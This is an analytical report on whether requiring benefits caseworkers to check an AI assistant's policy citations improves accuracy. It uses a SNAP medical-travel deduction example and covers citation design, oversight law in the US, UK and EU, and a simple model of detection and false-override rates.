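# Does requiring caseworkers to check AI citations improve accuracy?

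## What caseworkers are asked to check

A caseworker helps people apply for benefits or decides their claims. Public agencies and charities have begun to give caseworkers AI assistants that answer questions about benefit rules and cite the policy behind each answer. The assistants still make mistakes, and the best model scored 76.93% on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) in October. The usual safeguard is a citation check, in which the caseworker must open the cited source and judge whether it supports the answer for this client before acting on it. This requirement puts a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect.

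Whether requiring caseworkers to check AI citations improves accuracy depends a good deal on what they are looking for. For example, a client of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food benefit formerly called food stamps, might ask whether the cost of driving to monthly medical appointments is deductible. A deduction lowers the income that the agency counts, which can raise the benefit.

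### The medical travel question

The federal regulation, published in the eCFR as *Income and deductions*, limits the medical deduction to the expenses of elderly or disabled household members, and only the part above $35 a month. Allowable expenses include the reasonable cost of transportation to treatment. A 63-year-old may therefore be able to deduct some of the cost of driving to treatment, while a 45-year-old without a disability can't deduct any of it, however long the drive.

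The size of a client's medical deduction depends partly on the state. In *Excess Medical Deduction* (2026), the Georgia Division of Family and Children Services gives the example of an elderly client who drives 65 miles a month to appointments and the pharmacy. At the state's mileage rate of 72.5 cents, that comes to $47.13. The federal formula would give a deduction of $12.13, the amount above $35. But Georgia has approval to use a standard medical deduction of $161 a month for households with an elderly or disabled member whose recurring medical expenses exceed $35, so this client gets $161. A caseworker who found the right federal regulation and applied it correctly would still set the deduction almost $149 a month too low.

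Georgia counts mileage only if the vehicle belongs to someone in the household, and counts the actual fare for a bus or taxi. It spreads a one-time bill over the months for which it has approved the household, so a $250 hospital bill becomes $20.83 a month and does not by itself qualify the household for the flat amount. Georgia accepts the client's own statement of miles driven, but *SNAP Deductions* (2026), from Louisiana's manual, refers to the cost of "verified" transportation. Connecticut allows medical expenses from the month a person turns 60 or receives a disability determination, so the right answer for one client can change from one month to the next.

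The regulation and the state manuals are primary policy sources. A primary policy source is the statute, regulation or official manual that states the rule, rather than a summary of it on a website.

### From the question to the citation

Nava PBC, a company that works with government agencies on technology, has built an assistant for this kind of question. Its users include caseworkers who reach clients through Imagine LA, a Los Angeles nonprofit. Chen, Esposito and colleagues tested the assistant in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model first fetches passages from chosen documents and then answers from them.

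Nava PBC's *Refining an AI chatbot that cites its sources* describes the steps. Software first cuts the documents into passages, because a policy manual can run to more than 1,000 pages and the model that measures relevance reads only about 500 words at a time. When a caseworker types a question, that model scores how closely each passage matches it in meaning. The software sends the best matches to a large language model, which uses them to write a short answer. Nava limits the documents to a hand-picked set, the same official materials caseworkers train on. It also instructs the language model to say it does not know when those materials don't contain the answer.

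A citation is separate from the answer it supports, and there are two ways to make one. A language model can write the citation the same way it writes the answer, but this doesn't guarantee that the document exists or that the quoted words appear in it. Nava PBC's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* describes the other method, which Nava chose. The model reports only which documents and paragraph numbers it used, and ordinary software then copies those paragraphs verbatim from the source and adds a link.

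Diana Griffin, a senior product manager at Nava, told a webinar that the citations "are not touched by the LLM", according to Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost*. The quoted words are unaltered, but the same system that writes the answer also selects which excerpts the caseworker sees. Nava at first displayed the full 500-word passages, which often began in the middle of one topic and ended in the middle of another, and were too long to read while on the phone with a client. Splitting the documents into single paragraphs made the quotations readable but the answers worse, because the model had less context. The third design gives the model long passages and shows the caseworker only the paragraphs that the model rates as most relevant.

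Suppose a caseworker asked an assistant of this design, loaded with Georgia's manual, whether a client can deduct mileage to the doctor. A likely match is the transportation row in the manual's chart of allowable costs. That row lists mileage to the doctor and the pharmacy in a household vehicle, along with which rate to use. It doesn't mention age or disability, because that condition appears at the start of the section. The assistant could answer yes, quote the row exactly and link to the right page, but the answer would be wrong for the 45-year-old.

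Government caseworkers may soon have a similar tool. On May 8, 2026, the civic technology nonprofit Code for America (2026) announced the SNAP Policy Navigator together with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Code for America's *Our Anthropic partnership* lists the Navigator as the partnership's first pilot. The tool connects Claude to federal, state and county SNAP policies through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data. Code for America describes every response as based on verified policy, but its announcement does not explain how the tool produces citations, or whether software copies the quotations or Claude writes them. An agency considering the Navigator should ask, because the answer determines how much checking its staff must do.

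### Three questions a check can ask

One check is whether the cited source exists. If software copies the quotation and builds the link, there is little doubt that it does. If the model wrote the citation, somebody has to find the document. This check is the quickest but the least informative, since a real document can still be the wrong one.

*Does the source support the answer?* Nava gives an example from its own prototype. A user asked about the Earned Income Tax Credit and the assistant's answer was about that credit, but the quotation under it came from material on the Child Tax Credit, a different program. Nava reasonably uses the example to argue for direct quotation, since a user who reads the quotation can see the mismatch but would probably miss it if given only a link to a long document. The example also shows that a quotation can be copied verbatim and still be irrelevant.

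Caseworkers are also asked to check whether the cited rule is current and complete for the client, since even a faithful quotation from a primary policy source can mislead. In August 2026, the eCFR's text of the federal SNAP regulation still listed basic internet fees among the shelter costs a household may deduct. The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, explains in its implementation guidance that Congress barred internet costs from that deduction in July 2025, effective on enactment. An assistant could therefore quote the regulation word for word from the government's own website more than a year after that part of it stopped applying.

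Missing information is harder to notice. The transportation row in Georgia's chart and the federal $35 rule are both current, and the $35 rule supports an answer of $12.13. To see what is missing from either, the caseworker has to read beyond the quotation, sometimes in a document the assistant never cited, and has to know the client's age, disability status and car. Nava's assistant can flag content that may be out of date, which helps with part of this, but such a flag doesn't tell the caseworker that the client is 45.

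Time also limits what caseworkers can check. One of the helpers Nava interviewed said they could put a client on hold for only two minutes at a time. That is enough to read a quoted paragraph, but rarely enough to read a manual section with three charts and five worked examples. A duty to "verify the citation" does not specify which of these the caseworker must read.

### Advising a client and deciding a claim

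The word "caseworker" covers two jobs. Helpers advise people on what to apply for but cannot grant benefits. Eligibility workers are the agency employees who exercise the states' power to certify households for SNAP. Nava's users are helpers, including call-center specialists, community health workers and nonprofit staff. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) also studies nonprofit caseworkers, who often guide clients through a dozen or more complex programs. The SNAP Policy Navigator is for government staff.

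The same wrong answer has different effects depending on whether a helper or an eligibility worker accepts it. If a helper tells the 45-year-old that the mileage counts, an eligibility worker will review the claim and may catch the mistake. If a helper tells the 63-year-old that it does not count, the client may never mention the driving to the agency, which then has nothing on file to correct. An eligibility worker who accepts either answer uses it directly to calculate a benefit amount. Applying evidence about one job to the other therefore requires some care.

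Checking an answer about policy is also a different task from approving a decision about a person, and a reviewer can do one well but miss errors that the other would catch. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes the second task. In preauthorization review, a caseworker makes a preliminary decision, and an experienced colleague checks the case for errors before the agency issues benefits. Chohlas-Wood imagines a language model that reads the file first and flags discrepancies, such as wages that do not match the pay stub, for the reviewer to confirm or dismiss. For the Georgia client, this reviewer would check whether the driver is really over 60 and whether someone typed the mileage correctly. A caseworker checking the citation would look at whether Georgia allows the deduction at all, and on what terms.

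In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, review guided by risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review that combined the scores with AI flags. The simulation assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that the AI flags, and that a reviewer who searches an unflagged part of a case has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there. These figures are not measurements of how well people check, but the main result held when Chohlas-Wood varied them.

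The phrase "human in the loop" can describe either task, so it is an ambiguous assurance. An agency can truthfully report that a worker makes every eligibility decision even if no worker has ever opened a citation.

### Following the machine too much, or too little

Caseworkers can make two kinds of error with an AI assistant. Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong, as when an eligibility worker enters a travel deduction for the 45-year-old because the assistant answered yes. Underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's advice in place of one's own search or judgment. An office may not notice this habit, partly because it does no visible harm as long as the assistant is right.

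A citation check meant to prevent overreliance can cause the opposite mistake, a false override, in which the checker replaces a right AI answer with a wrong one. Suppose the assistant correctly gives $161 for the Georgia driver and cites both the federal regulation and the state manual. A conscientious worker opens the regulation, finds the $35 formula, and changes the deduction to $12.13. The worker checked a primary policy source and still introduced an error. Judging a checking rule therefore requires counting its false overrides as well as measuring its detection rate, the share of wrong AI answers that a check catches and corrects. The override rate, the share of all AI outputs that people change, cannot replace either measure because it counts good and bad corrections together. At the other extreme, a rubber stamp is an approval given without an examination that could have changed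 the result.

### Why the states are in a hurry

Until now the federal government has paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. The July 2025 budget law (H.R. 1, or the One Big Beautiful Bill Act) requires states that make too many payment errors to pay a share. The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits. It comes from a sample of cases that state auditors reinvestigate, including through interviews, and it excludes errors below a tolerance ($56 in fiscal year 2024). The schedule below follows the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026).

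| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

USDA (2026) announced in June that the national rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in payments that were too high or too low. A state at that rate would fall in the top band.

Under current law, the payments begin on October 1, 2027. States with error rates of 13.33% or more get extra time, and OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) lists Georgia among them. Other states may also get extra time under a farm bill that the leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees unveiled on December 6, 2026. The bill would delay cost-sharing until fiscal year 2030, as Higham (2026) reported in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*. Two days later, it still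 needed congressional approval, according to Marketplace's *New farm bill would give states more time to fix SNAP errors* (2026).

The 2025 law also raised states' share of SNAP's administrative costs from about half to 75%, effective October 1, 2026. An hour that an eligibility worker spends reading policy now costs the state roughly 50% more. The law therefore gives states a reason to want more accurate decisions, but also a reason to limit the staff time spent on careful checking.

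States also have less incentive to catch mistakes that deny benefits to eligible people. The headline rate does not count these denials, as the finance commentator Michael Ryan points out in Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. If an assistant's mistake leads to one, the client loses the benefit, but the state's share of costs does not change.

States are turning to AI under this pressure. In a survey by the Urban Institute and the American Public Human Services Association (APHSA), 32 of 39 states were using or considering AI or automation to reduce payment errors, APHSA reported in July 2026. Most of the purchases on record are for case review. Blake reports that Nevada has spent about $1 million on software that scores potential errors by risk, that West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product, and that Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning.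 Michigan already runs an AI case-review tool. Assistants that answer policy questions are at an earlier stage, and many agencies are still evaluating them. Advocates told Axios that they see little evidence of safeguards around any of this technology (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*). States don't fully control how fast they adopt it, because new SNAP software needs federal permission, as Marketplace notes.

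## What laws and agency rules require

Most rules that require human involvement don't mention citations. Some require only that a person sign the decision, and others that the person be able to overrule the machine. Fewer rules require the person to open the cited source, and these come mainly from courts and from guidelines for public staff. Very few require any proof that anyone did.

### A worker who signs

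SNAP has a staffing rule that long predates AI assistants. Under the eCFR's *Program administration and personnel requirements*, state employees hired through a merit system, meaning for their qualifications, must interview applicants. Volunteers and other outsiders may not certify anyone for benefits, with exceptions for disaster victims, rural Alaska and some households that receive federal disability or old-age payments. Outsiders may help people apply, as Nava's users do. USDA's *Core Requirements* likewise reserves eligibility decisions for merit staff.

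The section was last amended in 2000 and does not cover how workers find out what the policy is. An eligibility worker complies with the staffing rule equally whether they certify the Georgia driver after copying $12.13 from an AI assistant's answer or after reading the whole manual.

Congress first required merit staffing in the 1930s, for unemployment insurance, after complaints that states were filling benefit offices with political appointees. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as fair procedure and insulation from politics. It also reports that in 2023 nearly half of SNAP denials were improper or came without adequate notice. That figure combines wrong decisions with inadequate notices, but it suggests that a qualified employee's signature is weak evidence that a decision is right.

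USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) requires states only to notify the department of certain bots that follow fixed rules, and some of these bots act without a person. In Texas, a bot that finds a perfect match with death records updates the case and sends a notice of adverse action to a one-person household. Georgia's bot prepares some renewal applications and flags mismatches, but a merit worker must review the case before renewing the benefits.

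A state must get USDA's approval before it uses AI. The state must explain how the technology will affect the duties of merit staff, how the state will audit the technology's individual actions if a client appeals, and how it will monitor accuracy. USDA's memo does not require a state to explain how workers will check the AI's answers, or to measure how well they do it. The memo is addressed to state agencies, so it appears not to cover an AI assistant that a nonprofit gives its own helpers.

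USDA's *Process and Technology Improvement Grants* (2026) offered up to $5 million in total, but only for the kinds of automation that the department already accepts on notice. A state that wants an AI policy assistant would need another source of money.

States may soon be able to have people outside the merit system certify households. In *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), USDA told states in May that it was reviewing the merit requirement in light of new federal personnel guidance. In the meantime, states may propose demonstration projects in which other people, possibly contractors, certify households.

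Agencies describe their own safeguards in similar terms. A spokesperson for Michigan's health department told Proof News that the eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision, as Blake reports. Like the staffing rule, this statement only establishes who is responsible for the decision.

### A worker who can overrule the machine

European law first addressed a different risk, that a computer would decide alone. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

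The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, since an employee could approve whatever the computer produces. European data protection authorities tried to close it in guidelines on automated decisions, first adopted in 2017. Under these guidelines, human involvement must be more than token, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for how likely a person was to repay, and a lender had refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22's protections by separating the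 scoring from the refusal.

*SCHUFA* matters for benefits offices because the court looked at what the human actually did with the score. By the same reasoning, an official who almost always adopts a machine's assessment of a client may not count as the decision-maker. It is much less certain that the judgment covers a policy assistant. A score predicts something about one person from that person's data, while a question about whether Georgia counts mileage may contain no personal data. A question that includes the client's age, disability and income is closer to the situation in *SCHUFA*.

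Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone. The provision took effect in February 2026. The act doesn't define "meaningful", but a minister can add detail through regulations.

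The UK's Information Commissioner's Office had already advised in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* that reviewers should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data, and take account of other factors. Of the rules about overruling a machine, this is the closest to a citation check, but input data are facts about the client. A reviewer could confirm that the Georgia client is 45 and drives a household car, and still not know that the deduction depends on age or disability.

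Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, though someone can be aware of the bias and still have it. The act does require an actual check in one setting, biometric identification, but not for benefits decisions. If a system identifies a person from biometric data, such as a face, two competent people must generally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it.

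The act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. An assistant that only looks up policy might be exempt, because the act excludes some listed systems that do preparatory work and pose no significant risk. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its assessment before putting the system on the market and must still register the system, as the amending law on EUR-Lex confirms.

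That amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, also delayed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply to benefits systems from December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Article 14 therefore does not yet bind any benefits agency.

In the United States, the main federal rule is M-25-21, a memorandum issued in April 2025 by OMB, the White House budget office. It sets conditions for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people. It lists deciding requests for critical benefits as a presumed high-impact use. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both this memorandum and its Biden-era predecessor to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

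OMB's memorandum avoids the problem created by the word "solely" because a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it. An agency therefore can't escape the conditions by adding a reviewer. For a high-impact use, it must test the system before deployment, train its operators, and give those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. It must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", but the memorandum does not define "suitable".

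Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the AI, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers and small pilots are exempt. The requirements also don't apply to a policy assistant if the agency decides that the assistant's answer merely informs its employee and is not a principal basis for the decision, documents this, and notifies the chief AI officer. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, not the state offices that decide SNAP claims or the nonprofits that help people apply.

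All of these rules protect a worker's power to disagree with the assistant, but that power is of little use if the worker sees no reason to disagree. A trained worker with full authority to overrule the assistant may still accept its "yes" for the 45-year-old, because the row it quotes is real and appears to settle the question.

### A worker who must open the source

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, found that government documents about AI often require "human oversight" without specifying how it would address the risks. Lawyers have a more precise duty. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025), the High Court of England and Wales held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's database of legislation and the official law reports, before advising a client or addressing a court. Sanctions range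 from an order to pay costs to referral to a regulator and proceedings for contempt.

In one of the two cases behind that ruling, a law centre was helping a man get housing from his local council, which is close to what a benefits helper does. But most helpers aren't lawyers, and they have no professional regulator or opposing counsel to check what they cite.

Some courts have tried to enforce the check in advance. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that they would not draft filings with generative AI or that a human would check the AI's text against print reporters or traditional legal databases. He warned that the court would strike filings from anyone who did not submit a certificate. Lawyers had to file the certificate when they first appeared in a case, so it was a promise about future work. The court could easily notice if a lawyer had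 not filed one, but not if a lawyer had ignored the promise to check.

Guidelines for public staff tend to rely on personal responsibility. The City of Boston's *Interim Guidelines for Using Generative AI* (2023) made employees responsible for verifying AI content by independently researching its claims, and told them to look for inaccurate links and references. Enforcement relied largely on asking employees to disclose that they had used AI. Supervisors can use these disclosures to identify documents that might need another check, but not to confirm that the employee verified the content.

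In England and Wales, the judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI): Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* requires judges to check any information from an AI tool before relying on it. It covers tribunal judges, including those who hear benefits appeals. Judges are personally responsible for what they issue in their name, but they generally don't have to describe the research behind a judgment, so an appeal can expose a wrong statement of law without showing whether the judge checked it.

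Neither document is much help to a busy benefits office. Both are written for professionals with time to do research, and neither specifies how much the reader must read beyond a quoted passage.

### Proof that somebody looked

The most detailed proposal for enforcement comes from Helming and Marsh of AlgorithmWatch. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, they complain that guidelines tell people to check AI outputs without specifying what to look for. They propose that every piece of work involving a chatbot have one named owner, who would keep a short record of what the chatbot contributed and what they accepted and challenged. A designated colleague would read the record before the work went any further. If there were no trace of the prompts, the checks and the resulting changes, the work would go back.

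Returning the work enforces the rule, because skipping the check no longer saves the owner any time. Helming and Marsh want managers to plan for these steps even under pressure. But they wrote mainly for officials and politicians who use chatbots to develop policy, and they treat automated welfare rulings as a separate problem. A ministerial brief can take days, while Nava's helpers might have two minutes with a client on hold. A caseworker's version of the record would have to be much shorter, perhaps the section number, the date of the manual page and a note of the condition that decided the case.

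US benefits law already requires some citations. When a SNAP client appeals, federal fair hearing rules require a written decision that identifies the supporting evidence and the relevant federal regulations. In Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, a notice of adverse action must name the specific regulations that support the action, or the change in law that requires it.

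These duties help clients, who can look up the rule and dispute it, but they date from a time when a worker who wrote a citation had usually found it first. An AI assistant can now supply the regulation's number along with the answer, and a worker can paste both into the notice. The file would look the same whether or not anyone had opened the regulation. Software could log that a worker clicked the link and how long the page stayed open, but this would not show that the worker read the condition at the start of the section.

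### Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms rest on a mistaken assumption about people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some prohibit solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input.

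All of these policies depend on people being able to judge an algorithm's output, notice when it is wrong and overrule it for good reasons. Green reviews research suggesting that people can't do this reliably. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm as well as failing to help, because they make a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can also blame the worker who was supposed to catch it.

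Much of the research that Green draws on concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Checking a cited answer is easier in at least one respect, because a caseworker who doubts it can open the manual, while a judge who doubts a prediction has nothing to look up. So Green's conclusion does not necessarily apply to citation checks, and experiments with caseworkers and other officials are needed to determine how far it does.

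Green's remedy is more convincing because it does not depend on people always failing. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval.

An agency could test whether its workers catch a policy assistant's mistakes by using seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among the AI's answers. It might give 50 workers a set of answers that includes the wrong "yes" for the 45-year-old, then count how many wrong answers they correct and how many right ones they make wrong. This test would take far less effort than retraining a whole workforce around a check that may not work.

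Current US rules don't require agencies to measure how often caseworkers catch an AI assistant's errors. USDA wants states to monitor the technology's accuracy, and OMB wants agencies to test AI before deploying it. An agency could do both by testing the assistant alone, without learning how many errors its caseworkers catch.

Ho and colleagues reach a similar position through constitutional law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the 1976 case that governs how much process the government owes people before it takes away a benefit, the US Supreme Court told judges to weigh "the risk of an erroneous deprivation". Ho and colleagues reason that an agency can't know this risk unless it measures it for both its human workers and its machines. They conclude that adopting AI without evaluation probably violates due process and is probably arbitrary under administrative law. Their argument isn't settled law,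 but if courts accepted it, agencies would be legally required to do what Green proposes as good practice.

### Reasons that do not depend on error rates

The best reply to Green is that catching mistakes is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish this corrective role from several others, including giving reasons for a decision, taking responsibility for it, and treating the person affected with respect. On this view, it would be wrong to remove human review merely because a trial found that reviewers miss most errors.

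Parts of the law already cover concerns other than accuracy. OMB's list of risks from AI includes inaccurate output and, as a separate item, using AI where people reasonably expect a human to be primarily responsible for the decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before the state ends their benefits, and that the decision-maker should state the reasons and the evidence relied on. An AI system that gave no reasons would not meet that standard, even if its decisions were always accurate.

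Clients may value human involvement for more ordinary reasons than dignity. APHSA (2025) held three focus groups with current or recent SNAP clients and, based on them, recommended that skilled staff take part at every stage of AI use to safeguard accuracy and quality. If clients expect this from a human reviewer, a reviewer who is there only for dignity would disappoint them.

The reply is a convincing defense of keeping a responsible person in benefits decisions, but a less convincing defense of the citation check, because a client can have a courteous interview, a named decision-maker and a right of appeal even if the worker never opens a source. The check does most to help clients contest decisions, since a worker who has read the rule can explain it and a client who knows the rule can dispute it. Accountability depends more on the worker's time and authority, because holding workers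 responsible for an answer they had two minutes to verify mostly protects the agency.

These other benefits also require a decision that the client can contest. If an eligibility worker wrongly refuses the 63-year-old's deduction, the client can ask for a hearing, and a hearing officer must identify the regulation. A client who gets a wrong answer from a helper has no decision to appeal, so a check is useful there only if it catches the error.

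## When a check should improve accuracy, in theory

A citation check can remove errors, but it can also add them. Four quantities determine which effect is larger. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, the share of its answers that are wrong, and let *v* be the share of answers that caseworkers really check. Let *d* be the detection rate and *f* the share of right answers that a check wrongly overturns. The error rate after checking is then:

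final error = e − v[e·d − (1 − e)·f]

Inside the brackets, e·d is the share of checked answers that the AI got wrong and the caseworker corrected. The term (1 − e)·f is the share that the AI got right and the caseworker changed to a wrong answer. Checking improves accuracy only if e·d exceeds (1 − e)·f.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant gets 15% of its answers wrong, and that a check corrects 60% of the wrong answers (d = 0.6) but overturns 2% of the right ones (f = 0.02). Out of 1,000 answers, 150 are wrong. Checking every answer corrects 90 of these but overturns 17 of the 850 right ones, which leaves 77 wrong answers, or 7.7%. If caseworkers check only one answer in five, the error rate is 13.5%, not much better than the 15% without checking.

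Suppose the office gets a better assistant that errs 3% of the time, and its staff check exactly as well as before. Out of 1,000 answers, they correct 18 of the 30 wrong ones and spoil about 19 of the 970 right ones, so full checking raises the error rate to 3.14%. Checking breaks even when the AI's error rate is f/(d + f), or about 3.2% with these values.

| AI error rate | After checking one answer in five | After checking every answer | Staff time per net error avoided, at two minutes a check |
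|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13.5% | 7.7% | 27 minutes |
| 5% | 4.8% | 3.9% | About 3 hours |
| 3% | 3.03% | 3.14% | No net errors avoided |

Two minutes, roughly how long one helper could leave a client on hold, may be too short for a citation check. Chohlas-Wood cites a state's case review timings, in which experienced staff took under 5 minutes to check income alone and would have needed about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. If a citation check also took 7.5 minutes, avoiding each net error would take about an hour and three-quarters of checking with the assistant that has a 15% error rate, and more than eleven hours with the one that has a 5% error rate.

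Whether checking is worth the time depends on how serious an error is. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of a mistake that takes someone ten hours to fix. In that case, two-minute checks with the detection and override rates above would save more time than they take once the AI's error rate passed about 3.8%. The best model scored about 77% on the benefits benchmark in October, which suggests that current assistants' error rates can be well above that threshold.

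The result is very sensitive to f, because there are usually many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct outputs. If every objection had led to a changed answer, the break-even error rate would have been about 18.5%, and checking the assistant with a 15% error rate would have reduced accuracy. But the experts often noticed a problem without acting on it. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Doubts that change no answer count toward neither d nor f. For example, a worker who doubts a correct answer and then confirms it in the manual loses some time but doesn't reduce accuracy.

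### What a requirement changes

Requiring caseworkers to check citations mainly raises v. Since v multiplies everything in the brackets, more checking makes the gain or loss in accuracy larger but can't turn one into the other.

The rule may also lower d if staff comply by checking faster. Lijo uses a formula from search theory in which the chance of missing a mistake falls exponentially with checking time. If a mistake takes five minutes to find on average, a two-minute check catches 33% of mistakes and a 7.5-minute check 78%. The 60% in the worked example is therefore high for a two-minute check. An office that checked every answer but caught only 20% of the errors would end up at 13.7%, about the same as one that checked a fifth of its answers properly.

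When checking is optional, people tend to decide whether it is worth the trouble. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the benefit of engaging with a task against the effort it takes, and overrely on the AI when the effort outweighs the benefit. A caseworker has to make that effort immediately, while a client waits, but most of the benefit goes to the client or to whoever would have had to fix the case.

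Misjudging the AI makes this worse. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra mistakes. A worker who believes the AI errs ten times as often as it does loses only about 7 minutes. The model is about time and leaves out false overrides, so it understates the risk of too much checking. It still gives offices a reason to tell staff how often their assistant is wrong.

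Some actions that look like checks should not count toward v. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced silent defects, meaning faulty work with no visible sign of failure. Participants were often highly confident while missing these defects. They made generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it. Similarly, a benefits worker might open Georgia's chart, confirm that it lists mileage, and close it. That worker has complied with the rule, but the check does not make the 45-year-old client's decision any more accurate.

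### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured this in a laboratory by asking people to search images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of a hospital's screening service. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. The researchers acknowledge that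 the two settings differed in other ways too, but radiologists would probably try harder when they believe the patients are real.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players in an airport-security game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Caseworkers may miss rare AI errors in the same way. A better assistant makes errors less often, and even a mediocre one may make any particular kind of error rarely. For example, a caseworker might see a wrong answer every day but only once a year see one that omits an age condition.

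Some evidence suggests that checking can still help when errors are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people become much less willing to say that they see one, but found no reliable sign that people become worse at telling targets from other things. (Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average is probably too high.) In the formula, d and f would therefore fall together. Suppose that with the 3% assistant, caseworkers become so reluctant to object that d falls to 0.4 and f to 0.01. Full checking would then reduce the error rate to 2.8%, whereas the checkers in the worked example, who objected more readily, raised it to 3.14%. Reluctance is therefore partly a sensible response to a reliable assistant. Even so, it would take more than 14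 hours of two-minute checks to reduce the number of errors by one.

Caseworkers may also behave differently from people searching images. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, but a caseworker who accepts a wrong answer may never find out. In some experiments, people who sorted items into categories without feedback did the opposite, widening the category as its members became rarer. Deciding whether a passage supports an answer is arguably more like sorting than like searching for a tumor. If so, caseworkers with a very good assistant might start finding fault with right answers, and f would rise.

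Boredom probably contributes too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Wolfe's group tried seven simple remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them increased detection. That remedy used short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

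### Reliable machines and their monitors

Complacency is the failure to monitor a machine closely enough because it usually works. In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that it occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A helper who is talking to a client, typing notes and reading an AI answer is in this position.

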